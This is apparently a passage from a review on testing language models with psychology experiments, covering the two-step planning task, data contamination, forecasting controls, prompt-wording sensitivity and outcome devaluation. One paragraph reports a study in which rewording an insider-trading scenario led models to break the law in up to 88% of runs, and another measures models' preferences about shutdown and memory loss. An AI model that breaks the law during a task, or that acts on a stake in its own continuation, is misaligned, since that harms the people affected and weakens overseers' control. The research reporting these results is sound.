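The published rule is only a summary of what planners do on average, and in some rounds a planner breaks it. Suppose a learner puts the chance of treasure at 0.9 on planet X and 0.2 on planet Y. It takes ship X, which strays to planet Y, and finds treasure there. With the learning rate of 0.5 used earlier, its estimate for planet Y rises to 0.6. The ships are then worth:

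- Ship X: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81
- Ship Y: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

The planner stays with ship X, because one lucky trade does not make planet Y the better destination, while a system that follows the rule switches. Binz and Schulz's tests and the regression in *CogBench* pool such rounds with all the others, so they cannot distinguish the two.

### New stories with the same result

Another safeguard is to write new items after the models' developers have collected the training text. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, did this with an experiment on how people apply rules. In one published vignette, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent interruptions by unruly pets. A customer with an unruly dog violates both the text and the purpose of the rule, a blind customer with a guide dog violates only the text, and a customer with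 a naughty monkey violates only the purpose. Nunes and colleagues wrote matching vignettes with new characters and details. They gave the old and new versions to 115 people and to four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90b) whose training text predated the new vignettes.

Text and purpose both affected the judgments of the people and of all four models. People gave the text slightly less weight in the new vignettes than in the old ones (estimated effects of 2.78 and 3.08), and all four models shifted in the same direction. Nunes and colleagues had not predicted this shift, and no earlier publication could have described it, so memorised answers cannot explain it. The result does not exclude paradigm contamination, because the new vignettes keep the conflict between text and purpose from the published experiments.

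A second experiment by Nunes and colleagues tested whether language models show a known human effect. People who have to answer within four seconds give more weight to a rule's purpose, and people who have to wait 15 seconds give more weight to its text. The researchers told the models about these time limits. The answers from GPT-4o and Llama did not shift, but those from Claude 4.5 Haiku, tested later, shifted as people's do on both text and purpose. The models produced a single token either way, so the limits gave them no more or less time to think. The most natural explanation is therefore that Claude had learned from text how hurried and unhurried people judge. Nunes and colleagues conclude that their results as a whole count against rote memorisation, but some models could still be imitating people in this way.

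### What happens when the prompt names the experiment

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, a participant judges which of three lines matches a fourth after several people working with the experimenter have all given the same wrong answer. Human participants go along with them about 37% of the time. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Joy Bose adapted the experiment for three language models. The prompt either named the Asch experiment or presented a routine group task, and the model compared either lines, as in the original, or strings of invented symbols. The table gives the percentage of trials on which each model conformed, from 120 trials per cell.

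| Model | Lines, unnamed | Symbols, unnamed | Lines, named | Symbols, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.3 | 39.2 |

The version that used lines without naming the experiment is closest to what the models have probably read, but no model conformed in it. Published descriptions of a famous result are therefore not enough to make a model reproduce it. Naming the experiment made no difference to the two Llama models but greatly changed the behaviour of gpt-oss-120B, which sometimes stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer.

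Bose warns that the name may have acted as an instruction. A model told that it is a participant in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment may take this as a request to behave like Asch's participants. It would help to separate the explanations if a model were shown a group's wrong answers but told that the study was about some other effect. A model that follows labels should then show that other effect, while one that identifies the task for itself should still conform. Bose has not yet run this test. On either explanation, gpt-oss-120B was drawing on what it knew about the Asch experiment or on the hint in the word "conformity".

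Bose tested four more effects on gpt-oss-120B alone, and they did not follow the same pattern. One was anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. On the anchoring index, 0 means the number has no influence and 1 means the estimate moves all the way to it. People score about 0.49. The model scored 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities, whether or not the prompt named the effect. Relying on the number may be reasonable when the quantity is invented, since the prompt contains no other information about it.

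The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue a failing project because of what has already been spent on it. In people, past spending raises the rate of continuing by about 35 percentage points. In gpt-oss-120B, it never changed the rate by more than two points in either direction, even when the prompt named the effect. This is evidence against a simple form of the contamination worry, in which a model shows any famous effect it recognises.

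Framing is harder to interpret. People tend to prefer a sure option when a problem describes outcomes as gains and a gamble when it describes them as losses, a difference of about 0.50. In gpt-oss-120B, the difference was 0.02 without the name. With the name, it rose to 0.62 on the textbook problem and 0.79 on an invented one. Memory of the textbook statistic should have produced the larger effect on the textbook problem. But both results would fit a form of paradigm contamination in which the model has a general expectation that framing experiments find a difference between gains and losses. Each version used only one scenario, so the difference between them may not generalize. In the fifth task, dividing points between two groups, the model refused to answer on up to 24% of trials, and the refusals were too uneven across conditions for a clean comparison.

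Bose also added a one-sentence persona to some prompts. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B conformed on 46.2% of trials with lines but only 3.8% with symbols. Memory of the line experiment in particular would explain this drop. For gpt-oss-120B, conformity fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%, which suggests something more general. The Llama models also made more mistakes with symbols when no group was present, so the models can't be compared exactly. A skeptical, independent-minded persona removed conformity in all three models and reversed the framing effect in gpt-oss-120B. Bose treats these results as effects of an instruction rather than a personality trait, because the sentence about group harmony comes close to telling the model to conform.

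The spaceship prompts resemble Bose's unnamed condition because they tell a story without mentioning the two-step task. This makes it less likely that GPT-3 was acting out a known experiment. That argument is weaker for some of the prompts in *CogBench*. Model-basedness rose with step-back prompting, which has a model state the relevant general principles before it answers. Stating the principles could help a model plan, but could also lead it to recall the published analysis of the game.

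### Does recognising a study help a model to reproduce it?

Bose did not measure whether the models recognised the unnamed experiments. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked models directly in *HumanStudy-Bench*, which reconstructed 12 classic human studies and scored, from 0 to 1, how far the models' data supported the same conclusion as the human data. Ten models averaged 0.397. Liu and colleagues also used two methods to check for contamination in two of the studies.

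The researchers first rewrote the materials by paraphrasing them or replacing the names of people and places with generic descriptions. One study had found that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful. Four models reproduced this result with an average score of 0.968, which fell to 0.924 after paraphrasing and 0.916 without names. The other study used the Trust Game, in which one player sends money to a stranger, who receives a multiple of it and may return some. Scores there were low for all three versions, at 0.352 for the original, 0.321 after paraphrasing and 0.345 without names. The exact wording therefore contributed little to the scores in either study.

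Liu and colleagues then asked two models to identify the studies after seeing the materials.

| Model | Side effects: identified | Side effects: score | Trust Game: identified | Trust Game: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 0.998 | 95% | 0.293 |
| GPT OSS 120b | 5% | 0.997 | 65% | 0.353 |

GPT OSS 120b reproduced the side-effect result almost perfectly but rarely named the study. Both models usually identified the Trust Game but failed to reproduce its result. Recognizing a study was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing its result.

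These are only four combinations of model and study, and a model that can't name a study may still be influenced by text about it, just as people often forget where they learned something. The rewritten materials also keep the structure, quantities and response options of the originals, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so they test whether a model has memorised the wording, not whether it knows the design. The argument against contamination is strongest when a model recognises a study and still behaves differently from people, because contamination has then not produced the human result. That argument doesn't apply to GPT-3 in the spaceship game, where the model did show the expected pattern and the cause still has to be explained.

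A model may also produce an expected result without having read about the study. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to recall 14 of 180 papers, but none of the effect sizes it gave for them was close to the published one. However, *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4's predictions for a large set of survey experiments correlated 0.85 with the measured effects, and the correlation was similarly high for unpublished experiments that could not have been in its training text. A language model may therefore be able to work out the result of even a completely new design from other things people have written about themselves.

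### The extrapolation explanation

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, include this possibility in a standard of evidence. (Marc-André Schulz is not the Eric Schulz who tested GPT-3 with Binz.) Under what they call the extrapolation explanation, a model gives the response its training text predicts for the input, and no process shared with people produces it. Their main example is a 2025 experiment by Ben-Zion and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 a 20-item clinical anxiety questionnaire. GPT-4 scored in the range for no or low anxiety at first, in the high range after a story about a traumatic event such as an ambush, and in between when a relaxation text followed the story. Something like anxiety could produce these scores, but so could a system that continues the text in the way that writing about trauma and relaxation suggests.

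Schulz and Scheuber's test is a forecast by models that take no part in the experiment. If independent models can predict the result from the text alone, the experiment cannot tell a state from a continuation of text. The procedure has several safeguards:

- At least two forecasting models come from developers other than the maker of the tested model, because a copy of the tested model would share its weights as well as the public literature.
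- The forecasting models read the same text as the tested model, along with a statement of what the experimenters will measure. They predict the result for a person and for a language model, under several wordings.
- The experimenters decide beforehand how close a forecast must come to count as a match. They judge closeness against how much the results vary when they repeat the experiment.
- They ask each forecasting model whether it knows the study.

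When Schulz and Scheuber applied this to the anxiety experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B all answered that they did not know the experiment. All three still predicted the direction and size of both the rise after the trauma stories and the fall after the relaxation texts. The published effects are thus what one would expect of a person who had read those texts, and they provide no separate evidence of an anxious state in GPT-4. Two results did not match the forecasts. In the original experiment, GPT-4's score also fell after a vacuum-cleaner manual meant as a neutral control, but this fall did not reappear when Schulz and Scheuber ran the experiment again on four models. In those new runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score repeatedly fell further after the relaxation texts than any forecast had predicted. Schulz and Scheuber regard neither result as evidence of a state,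 but see Claude's larger fall as a reason to examine that model's inner workings.

A forecast needs a text that the forecasting models can read, so it does not work for behaviour that researchers have trained into a model's weights. For such behaviour, Schulz and Scheuber propose a told copy, an untrained copy of the original model that receives the training history as text in its context. If the told copy changes in the same way as the trained model, the change does not show that training did more than a description can. If the told copy does not change, training did something that the description did not, provided that the copy can use such descriptions in another task.

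*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports a similar comparison. Its researchers trained beliefs into ten models and also gave untrained models the same beliefs in the prompt, in some cases with 8 to 32 of the training examples. The most effective prompt shifted the choices of all ten models toward the belief, by 6.7 to 21.4 points. Reading about a belief can therefore produce at least part of the effect of training, so a trained model's behaviour is hard to interpret without this comparison.

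### How often researchers test for it

Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to a machine or induce a comparable state in one. No study of a machine trained on text had tested and ruled out the extrapolation explanation, because none had used a forecast or a told copy. The explanation remained untested for 27 studies. It did not apply to nine others, because the machine had never learned from text or received the same input in every condition. The remaining seven did not induce a state. In 12 studies, the published data already showed that a description, an instruction or a change in the content of the input could reproduce at least part of the effect.

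Two language models from different developers coded the 43 studies for the audit, and their classifications matched for 41 of them. No human coder checked the results. The sample consists of research on psychiatric states, so the audit does not show how often researchers neglect the problem in studies of planning or memory. Schulz and Scheuber themselves cite GPT-3's choices in the spaceship game as a sign that language models can learn in a goal-directed way, without reporting a forecast for that result.

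Prior exposure to a task undermines a test only when it supplies the response without the ability that the test is supposed to measure. Practice at planning makes someone a better planner, while an explanation of the scoring rule lets a person who never plans score like one who does. Psychologists apply the same standard to people, and have known since Martin Orne's work in 1962 that participants who guess the result an experimenter expects can produce it. A stricter standard that counted every resemblance to earlier material would leave no person able to pass a valid test, because people also depend on what they have read and practised. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that prior exposure strongly affects human performance on cognitive tests, and that it is unclear how different a new question must be from an old one to count as uncontaminated.

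Schulz and Scheuber concede that a correct forecast does not show that the process is absent, because a model that shared the process with people would give the same answers. It shows only that the experiment cannot decide between a shared process and extrapolation. A wrong forecast does not exclude extrapolation either, since the forecasting models may have made a mistake. Schulz and Scheuber consider it weaker evidence still when a copy of the model is told the history and does not show the change, because reading a history and training on it can have different effects. Nobody has measured how often the method errs in either direction, and Schulz and Scheuber have tried it on only one published result.

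### A proposed forecast for the two-step task

An experimenter could adapt the procedure to the spaceship game. The following steps are a proposal and not a published protocol:

1. Choose a model to test and at least two forecasting models from other developers. Ask each forecasting model what it knows about the two-step task.
2. Show the forecasting models the story and explain what a stay probability is, but do not show them any diaries. Ask them to predict the four stay probabilities, for common and rare flights that end in treasure or junk, once for a person and once for a language model.
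3. Decide how close a forecast must come to count as a match, in units of the variation between repeated sets of games.
4. Let the tested model play several sets of 200 games, and compare its stay probabilities with the forecasts.

The forecasting models would probably predict the planner's pattern, which has been in print since 2011. If they did, the standard analysis of the game could not distinguish planning from extrapolation. Withholding the diaries prevents a capable forecasting model from using them to work out the better ship. Its forecast would then depend on its own planning and would not show what the literature alone predicts.

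A more informative experiment would add diaries for which planning and the published rule disagree. The experimenter could write the earlier entries to show that the planets are about equally good in some games and that planet X is much better in others. In both kinds of game, ship X then strays to planet Y and finds treasure. The table gives the estimates from just before this flight.

| Estimated chance of treasure | Planner | Model-free learner | Follower of the published rule |
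|---|---|---|---|
| planet X 0.5, planet Y 0.5 | switches | stays | switches |
| planet X 0.9, planet Y 0.2 | stays | stays | switches |

Of these three, only the planner changes its response between the two rows. A learner that mixes planning with model-free learning would do the same if it gave planning enough weight. The experimenter would still need to ask for forecasts of these results, because a language model may have learned more from the literature than the simple rule.

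A language model may even have learned the planner's whole calculation from articles about the task. But if it carries out this calculation on a new diary, it represents where each ship goes and what each planet is worth, and using such a representation to choose is what "model-based" means. Its choices would then be model-based even though it learned the method from text, just as a person's would be if they had learned to plan from a book.

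## How far do wording, framing and answer format decide the result?

A system that works out which ship to take should choose the same ship when someone rewords the game without changing the problem. GPT-3 often fell short of this standard on classic vignettes. Besides reordering the cards in the four-card problem, Binz and Schulz made three changes:

- The cab problem states that 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. When Binz and Schulz asked how likely it was that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%.
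- In the best-known item of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting wrong answer is that the ball costs 10 cents. Binz and Schulz wrote that the bat costs $1.00 more than the bat, which is impossible, and GPT-3 still answered 10 cents.
- GPT-3 had correctly answered questions about whether a man could still have died if he had not taken a certain pill. When Binz and Schulz retold the problem with machines that turn on or off, it got some answers wrong and contradicted itself.

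Reordering the cards and replacing pills with machines did not change the correct answers, but GPT-3's answers got worse. The changes to the cab and bat problems did change the correct answers, and GPT-3 did not adjust properly. The score on a valid test has to stay the same when a change is irrelevant to the construct and shift when the change is relevant. These examples are single answers from an early model, so they are weak evidence about current models.

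### Wording and format in later models

*CognitivEval*, a system for running psychological tests on language models, varies the prompt automatically. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) used it to combine three paraphrases of each task's instructions with ten layouts that differ in punctuation, spacing and capital letters, and gave the resulting 30 prompts to six open models from 2024. In one task, the player has to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. The models sorted 27% to 44% of the cards correctly, compared with 70% to 80% for people. This gap remains after averaging over the 30 prompts, so one badly worded prompt can't explain it, but the basic text version of the task still could, because all 30 prompts share it.

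de Langis and colleagues also recorded the probability that each model assigned to the correct answer. When the task was to repeat digits in reverse order, one small model was equally accurate on lists of 15, 20 and 30 digits, but the probabilities showed that it was less sure of the longest lists. An experimenter who looked only at the written answers would have missed this.

How the options are presented matters too. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* reports five experiments in which GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 judged how similar things are. The order of the options and their labels both biased the answers, and GPT-4 was not always better than GPT-3. Oh and Demberg, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that biases of this kind had distorted earlier results on moral questions.

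Some reported effects are very large. In Aithos' *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, paraphrases and formatting changes to a story about insider trading moved three models from never breaking the law to breaking it in 70% to 88% of runs. These are the extremes for a single scenario, so a typical paraphrase probably has a smaller effect.

Scoring can also make models look more sensitive to wording than they are. A program that searches for one exact answer may reject a synonym, and some prompts elicit more synonyms than others. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge the answers instead. Scores then varied much less between prompts, and the ranking of models became more consistent. Scoring is unlikely to explain much of the sensitivity in the spaceship game, where a model only has to name a ship.

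### Why repeating one prompt does not help

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares repeating a prompt with rewording it. Four models answered about 400 factual and mathematical questions in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording. Answers to different wordings disagreed about the correct result more often than repeated answers to the same wording.

An invented example shows what this does to a score. Suppose researchers measure model-basedness in many language models and find three sources of variance:

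- 0.04 comes from real differences between models, averaged over all suitable wordings.
- 0.06 comes from the combination of model and wording, because each wording raises some models' scores and lowers others'.
- 0.20 is residual variance, such as luck with flights and treasure in a single game.

If each model plays r games with each of w wordings, the share of the variance in average scores that comes from real differences between models is:

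share = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.06/w + 0.20/(w × r))

With one wording and 100 games, the share is 0.04/0.102, or about 0.39. With ten wordings and 100 games each, it is 0.04/0.0462, or about 0.87.

| Wordings | Games per wording | Total games | Share due to real differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.39 |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.40 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.87 |

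Adding games reduces only the residual variance, so the share cannot exceed 0.40 with a single wording. Spreading the same 100 games over ten wordings raises it to 0.83.

A confidence interval that ignores wording would be too narrow. After 100 games with one prompt, the standard error from luck is √0.002, or about 0.045, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±0.09. But the choice of wording typically shifts a model's score by √0.06, or about 0.24, relative to other models. The formula also leaves out any effect that a wording has on all models equally. Such an effect doesn't change the models' ranking, but it would distort a comparison with people who read different instructions.

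An experimenter who tries many wordings but runs each only once may mistake random variation for an effect of the prompt, according to *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026). Telling the two apart requires several wordings and several runs of each. *ReliableEval* (2025) offers a method for estimating how many wordings a test needs.

Averaging results across wordings works only if every wording measures the same construct. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore requires all wordings to keep the same task, answer format and scoring. It recommends reporting the effects of choices like temperature or scoring method separately, because averaging over more wordings does not remove them.

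Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, did a similar calculation with real data. He asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations, in five formats. One format was a choice between two outcomes, and another asked directly for the exchange rate between them. Three models, including Claude, gave too few usable answers, so the main analysis covered five. Only 12.4% of the variance that distinguished these models was consistent across formats, and the other 87.6% depended on the particular combination of model, format and outcome. In simulated data with no effect of format, the share that depended on this combination exceeded 36.5% only one time in 20.

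The reliability of a model's ranking of the outcomes was 0.348 with all five formats, and Hung estimates that a reliability of 0.80 would take about 38 formats. The same formula gives only about 0.10 for a single format. However, the formats differ in more than wording. Choosing between two outcomes and naming an exchange rate are different problems, and people might answer them inconsistently too. The result shows that a preference measured in one format is a poor guide to the preference measured in another, but not which format, if any, measures a real preference.

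### People are sensitive to wording too

Sensitivity to wording is not enough to refute a test's validity, because few human tests would meet that standard. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that changes to instructions also affect people's answers to surveys. Instructions also change how people play the two-step task. The framing effect is itself a sensitivity to wording, and Binz and Schulz found it in GPT-3 too.

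It is useful to compare how much the same change affects people and models. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) does this with an adapted human decision task. A nudge makes one option easier or more tempting to choose without removing the others. The experiment used defaults, suggestions, highlighted information and nudges calculated from a theory of human choice. Nudges that slightly shifted people's choices had much larger effects on the models, sometimes raising their payoffs and sometimes lowering them. Asking the models to reason step by step or showing them human data did not reliably help. Some recent reasoning models came closer to human sensitivity, but only in some configurations.

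Measurement invariance fails if a default option barely affects people but largely decides a model's answer, because the same score then reflects the intended construct in people and the default in the model. Giving people and models identical instructions does not solve this problem.

### Which changes should move the score?

The definition of the construct determines which changes to a task are relevant, but human intuition is a poor guide to which ones will affect a model. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) reports that GPT-4's accuracy at counting items in a list depended on what it was counting and how often the item appeared. People think of counting as separate from the things counted, so these changes should not affect a measure of counting. If they do, the score measures something narrower than counting.

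A new cover story can be harder to classify, because it may change the decision as well as the wording. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, asked open models to divide a sum between themselves and another party. Most divided it about equally, but they kept more when the researchers presented the decision as a currency exchange. The arithmetic was the same, but the other party was no longer obvious, which gives even someone who cares about fairness less reason to share. The shift is therefore compatible with a real preference for fairness. Rewriting the game in the third person also changed the models' choices, and that change is harder to reconcile with such a preference.

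Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested wording changes that should affect the answer because they change the meaning. They altered a few words, or sometimes a single letter, in 30 short descriptions of moral and immoral acts. They had 374 people and four models rate how ethical the acts were, from −4 to +4. The table shows three of the items.

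| Original act | Reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| took a shortcut in a marathon to win | ran on the course in a marathon to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| cut off an elder's beard to shame him | cut off an elder's beard to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | campaigned to release rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |

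Across all 30 items, rewording changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average. The average change was 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained on human choices in experiments. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the original and reworded acts correlated at .99, so a researcher who checked only for consistency would have judged it extremely reliable, even though its ratings largely failed to reflect what the sentences meant.

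Many of the reworded acts are strange, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. A model might treat them as typing errors, even though it was told they were not. All four models are also old. The method is still useful because it catches a fault that paraphrases with the same meaning would not reveal, however many were tried.

An experimenter could apply both kinds of check to the spaceship game. Renaming the planets or listing the ships in a different order should leave a planner's score unchanged, and so should replacing ships with magic carpets, as Binz and Schulz did. Changing how often the ships stray should alter it. Take the earlier example, in which the learner has just found treasure after a rare flight and puts the chance of treasure at 0.75 on planet Y and 0.5 on planet X. If each ship reaches its usual planet with probability p, then for a planner:

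value of ship Y − value of ship X = (2p − 1) × 0.25

The difference is 0.10 in the standard game, where p is 0.7. It would be 0.20 if p were 0.9 and zero if p were 0.5. A planner that knew p was 0.5 would have no reason to prefer either ship, so the interaction between reward and flight should disappear, but a system that follows the published rule and goes by the ships' names would keep switching. The prompt would have to state the new probability, since a model can hardly learn it in 20 rounds. At temperature zero, p = 0.5 is a better test than p = 0.9, because a model may respond in the same way to differences of 0.10 and 0.20.

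### Does step-back prompting reveal planning or install it?

*CogBench* tested two instructions on five models (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Claude 1, Claude 2 and LLaMA-2). Chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to break the problem into steps and reason through them, raised model-basedness by 64.59% on average. Step-back prompting, which first asks for the key concepts and principles, raised it by 118.59%. An increase of that size would take a model from 1, the average person's score, to about 2.2. On a task about updating probabilities, step-back prompting helped less than chain-of-thought prompting (3.10% compared with 9.01%).

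One interpretation is that the models could already plan, but the usual prompt kept them from doing so. A model that must name a ship immediately cannot write down what each planet is worth and use those values in the next step. The step-back instruction doesn't mention ships, rare flights or planning, so any planning must come from the model's weights and the diary.

The other interpretation is that the instruction creates the behaviour, because the model writes a set of principles into its context and then follows them, as someone who cannot cook might follow a recipe. The score could also rise without any more planning if writing out the reasoning only makes the choices more consistent.

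An experimenter could separate these possibilities by changing what the model writes before choosing. In one condition, the model would write an equally long passage on an unrelated topic. In another, the experimenter would replace the model's principles with a description of model-free learning. If model-basedness rose after the unrelated passage, the content of the principles would not be the cause. If it fell sharply after the description of model-free learning, the text would be determining the model's strategy.

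Even then, the two interpretations are partly compatible. Someone who can multiply 37 by 48 on paper but not in their head can do multiplication, under one condition. Likewise, the claims "GPT-4 can plan when it writes out its reasoning" and "GPT-4 plans when it answers at once" need different evidence. A prediction about how a model will act in practice should be based on tests with prompts like those it will receive in use.

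### When a poor prompt hides an ability

A low score is ambiguous because every test also requires abilities it is not meant to measure, which psychologists call task demands. This problem came up when de Langis and colleagues gave models the flanker task, which involves responding to the middle letter of a string and ignoring the letters around it. In strings such as XXCXX, where X and C call for the same response, the models were almost always correct. In strings such as BBCBB, where B and C call for different responses, they were correct only about 40% to 60% of the time, compared with 93% to 96% for people.

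The models' errors may come from trouble finding the middle of a string, as de Langis and colleagues acknowledge, rather than from an inability to ignore distracting letters. Their high scores on strings like XXCXX do not rule this out, because any letter in such a string leads to the correct response. The size of the failure also fits poorly with distraction alone, since a model that always followed the surrounding letters would score 0% on the conflicting strings, while one that guessed would score 50%. Asking the models to name the middle letter of each string would help to distinguish the two explanations.

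An experimenter could run a similar check on the spaceship game by asking the model which planet ship X usually reaches and which planet currently offers the better chance of treasure. The questions should go in separate copies of the session so that they do not influence the game. If the model gets the first question wrong, the prompt has failed to convey where the ships go, and a low score is weak evidence about planning. If it answers both correctly but still chooses the wrong ship, it more likely failed to combine the two facts.

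More informative prompts often improve performance. In *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), adding detail reduced most measured cognitive biases by up to 14.9%, but increased one by up to 8.8%. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* concludes that repeatedly sampling one prompt underestimates what a model can do and overestimates how reliably it performs when users phrase things differently.

One failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. But trying many prompts and reporting only the best result makes a false positive more likely. If each of 20 independent wordings has a 5% chance of producing a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Experimenters should choose the wording using one set of games and measure the score on new ones. *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* (Crainic, Yee and Koh) proposes running and reporting all defensible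 prompts, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result.

### The same prompt before and after post-training

A base model, which has had no post-training, continues the text it receives, while a model post-trained to follow instructions treats the text as a request. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared the two kinds of model using transcripts of experiments with 208,021 people. They measured how much probability each model assigned to what each person did.

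Base models predicted people's responses better than post-trained models in almost every direct comparison. On average, models trained to follow instructions did worse by 0.11 standard deviations, and models trained to reason by 0.14. These differences are small but held across several prompt formats. For instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, a family of open models, the gap grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models were improving. Post-training also makes outputs less random, but further analyses showed that this alone does not explain the gap. Adding a participant's age, education and other personal details to the prompt made almost no difference.

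*CogBench* had found the opposite for models trained on human ratings. Models with this training were on average 11.7% closer to people on its ten behavioural scores than models without it. However, the studies measured different things, because *CogBench* had the models play the games themselves, whereas Binz and colleagues had them predict people's choices. *CogBench* also gives a reason not to treat versions of a model as interchangeable. LLaMA-2-70 and its chat version performed equally well in a game about inflating a balloon for money, but one never took a risk and the other always risked everything.

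A language model can be less human-like without being worse at what a test measures. In the two-step task, people mix model-based planning with model-free learning, so post-training that made a language model plan consistently would make it more model-based and less human-like.

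## Can a devaluation test be run on a system that has had no training phase?

In the two-step task, researchers infer planning from a pattern across many choices. Outcome devaluation tests more directly whether an action depends on its result, by making the reward worthless after training. Goal-directed action should then stop because it depends on the outcome's current value, while habitual action should continue because it is a response to a cue. A language model that is first given the task in a prompt has had no such training, so either result is hard to interpret.

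### How the test works in rats

The procedure comes from experiments with hungry rats by Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. It has three stages:

1. Training: a rat learns that pressing a lever brings sucrose pellets.
2. Devaluation: away from the task, the rat eats pellets and then receives an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After several such pairings it eats fewer pellets. Rats in a comparison group also get pellets and injections, but at separate times.
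3. Test: the rat can press the lever again, but pressing no longer brings pellets.

Suppose one press in ten brings a pellet and a pellet is worth 1 to a hungry rat. A press is then worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. After the illness, a pellet is worth 0. A goal-directed rat works out that a press is now worth 0.1 × 0 = 0 and stops pressing. A rat that relies on a stored value for pressing still has the old value of 0.1, because it has not pressed the lever since the pellets lost their worth. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe this as a general drawback of stored values, which are quick to use but stay out of date after a reward changes until new experience corrects them.

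The test is run without pellets. If the lever still delivered them, a rat relying on a stored value for pressing could learn from the unpleasant results and lower that value, so both kinds of rat would eventually stop. Rats also press less when no pellets arrive, even if the pellets haven't been devalued, so the experimenter needs the comparison group to see how much of the decline comes from devaluation.

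According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), a rat can adjust to devaluation only if it knows that pressing brings pellets and can judge pellets by its current needs. A rat that keeps pressing may lack one of these, or it may have both and press out of habit.

Researchers separate these possibilities by varying the amount of training. After moderate training, rats press less for a food that has lost its value, so they have the knowledge and can use it. After extensive training, or overtraining, they keep pressing. Brain research supports the idea that a separate process has taken over. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which rats remained sensitive to devaluation after researchers disrupted the dorsolateral striatum, a region linked to habits.

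Overtraining does not always have this effect, even in rats. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) rewarded rats after a certain number of presses, so faster pressing earned more food. Goal-directed control seemed to grow with training. Habits form more readily when a reward becomes available after a certain time and pressing faster earns little extra.

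### Do people form habits in the same way?

In *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) adapted the experiment for people. Patterns on a screen showed participants which button to press for M&Ms or corn chips. A reward became available every ten seconds on average, and participants could press as often as they liked. One group trained for 16 minutes on one day, and another trained six times as long over three days. Everyone ate one of the foods until it was no longer pleasant, then took a three-minute test without rewards.

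The 16 people in the one-day group pressed less for the food they had just eaten than for the other food, but the 15 people in the three-day group did not. This interaction between training and devaluation was significant (F(1,29) = 7.9, p < .05).

De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits through longer training. They made an outcome worthless by disconnecting the electrodes that gave a shock, removing an earpiece that played a loud noise, announcing that some coins had lost their value, or letting people eat until they were full.

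| Task | People | Brief training | Extended training | Training × devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue | p = .19 |
| Press a pedal to avoid a noise | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue | p = .062 |
| Press a key to earn coins | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue | p = .21 |
| Tricomi's task in New York | 64 | 1,897 presses on average | 8,642 presses on average | F < 1 |
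| Tricomi's task in Amsterdam | 51 | 2,105 presses on average | 11,407 presses on average | F < 1 |

In all five experiments people adjusted to devaluation, and longer training made no reliable difference. The noise experiment came closest to an effect, but people with 96 trials per cue were no less sensitive to devaluation than those with four.

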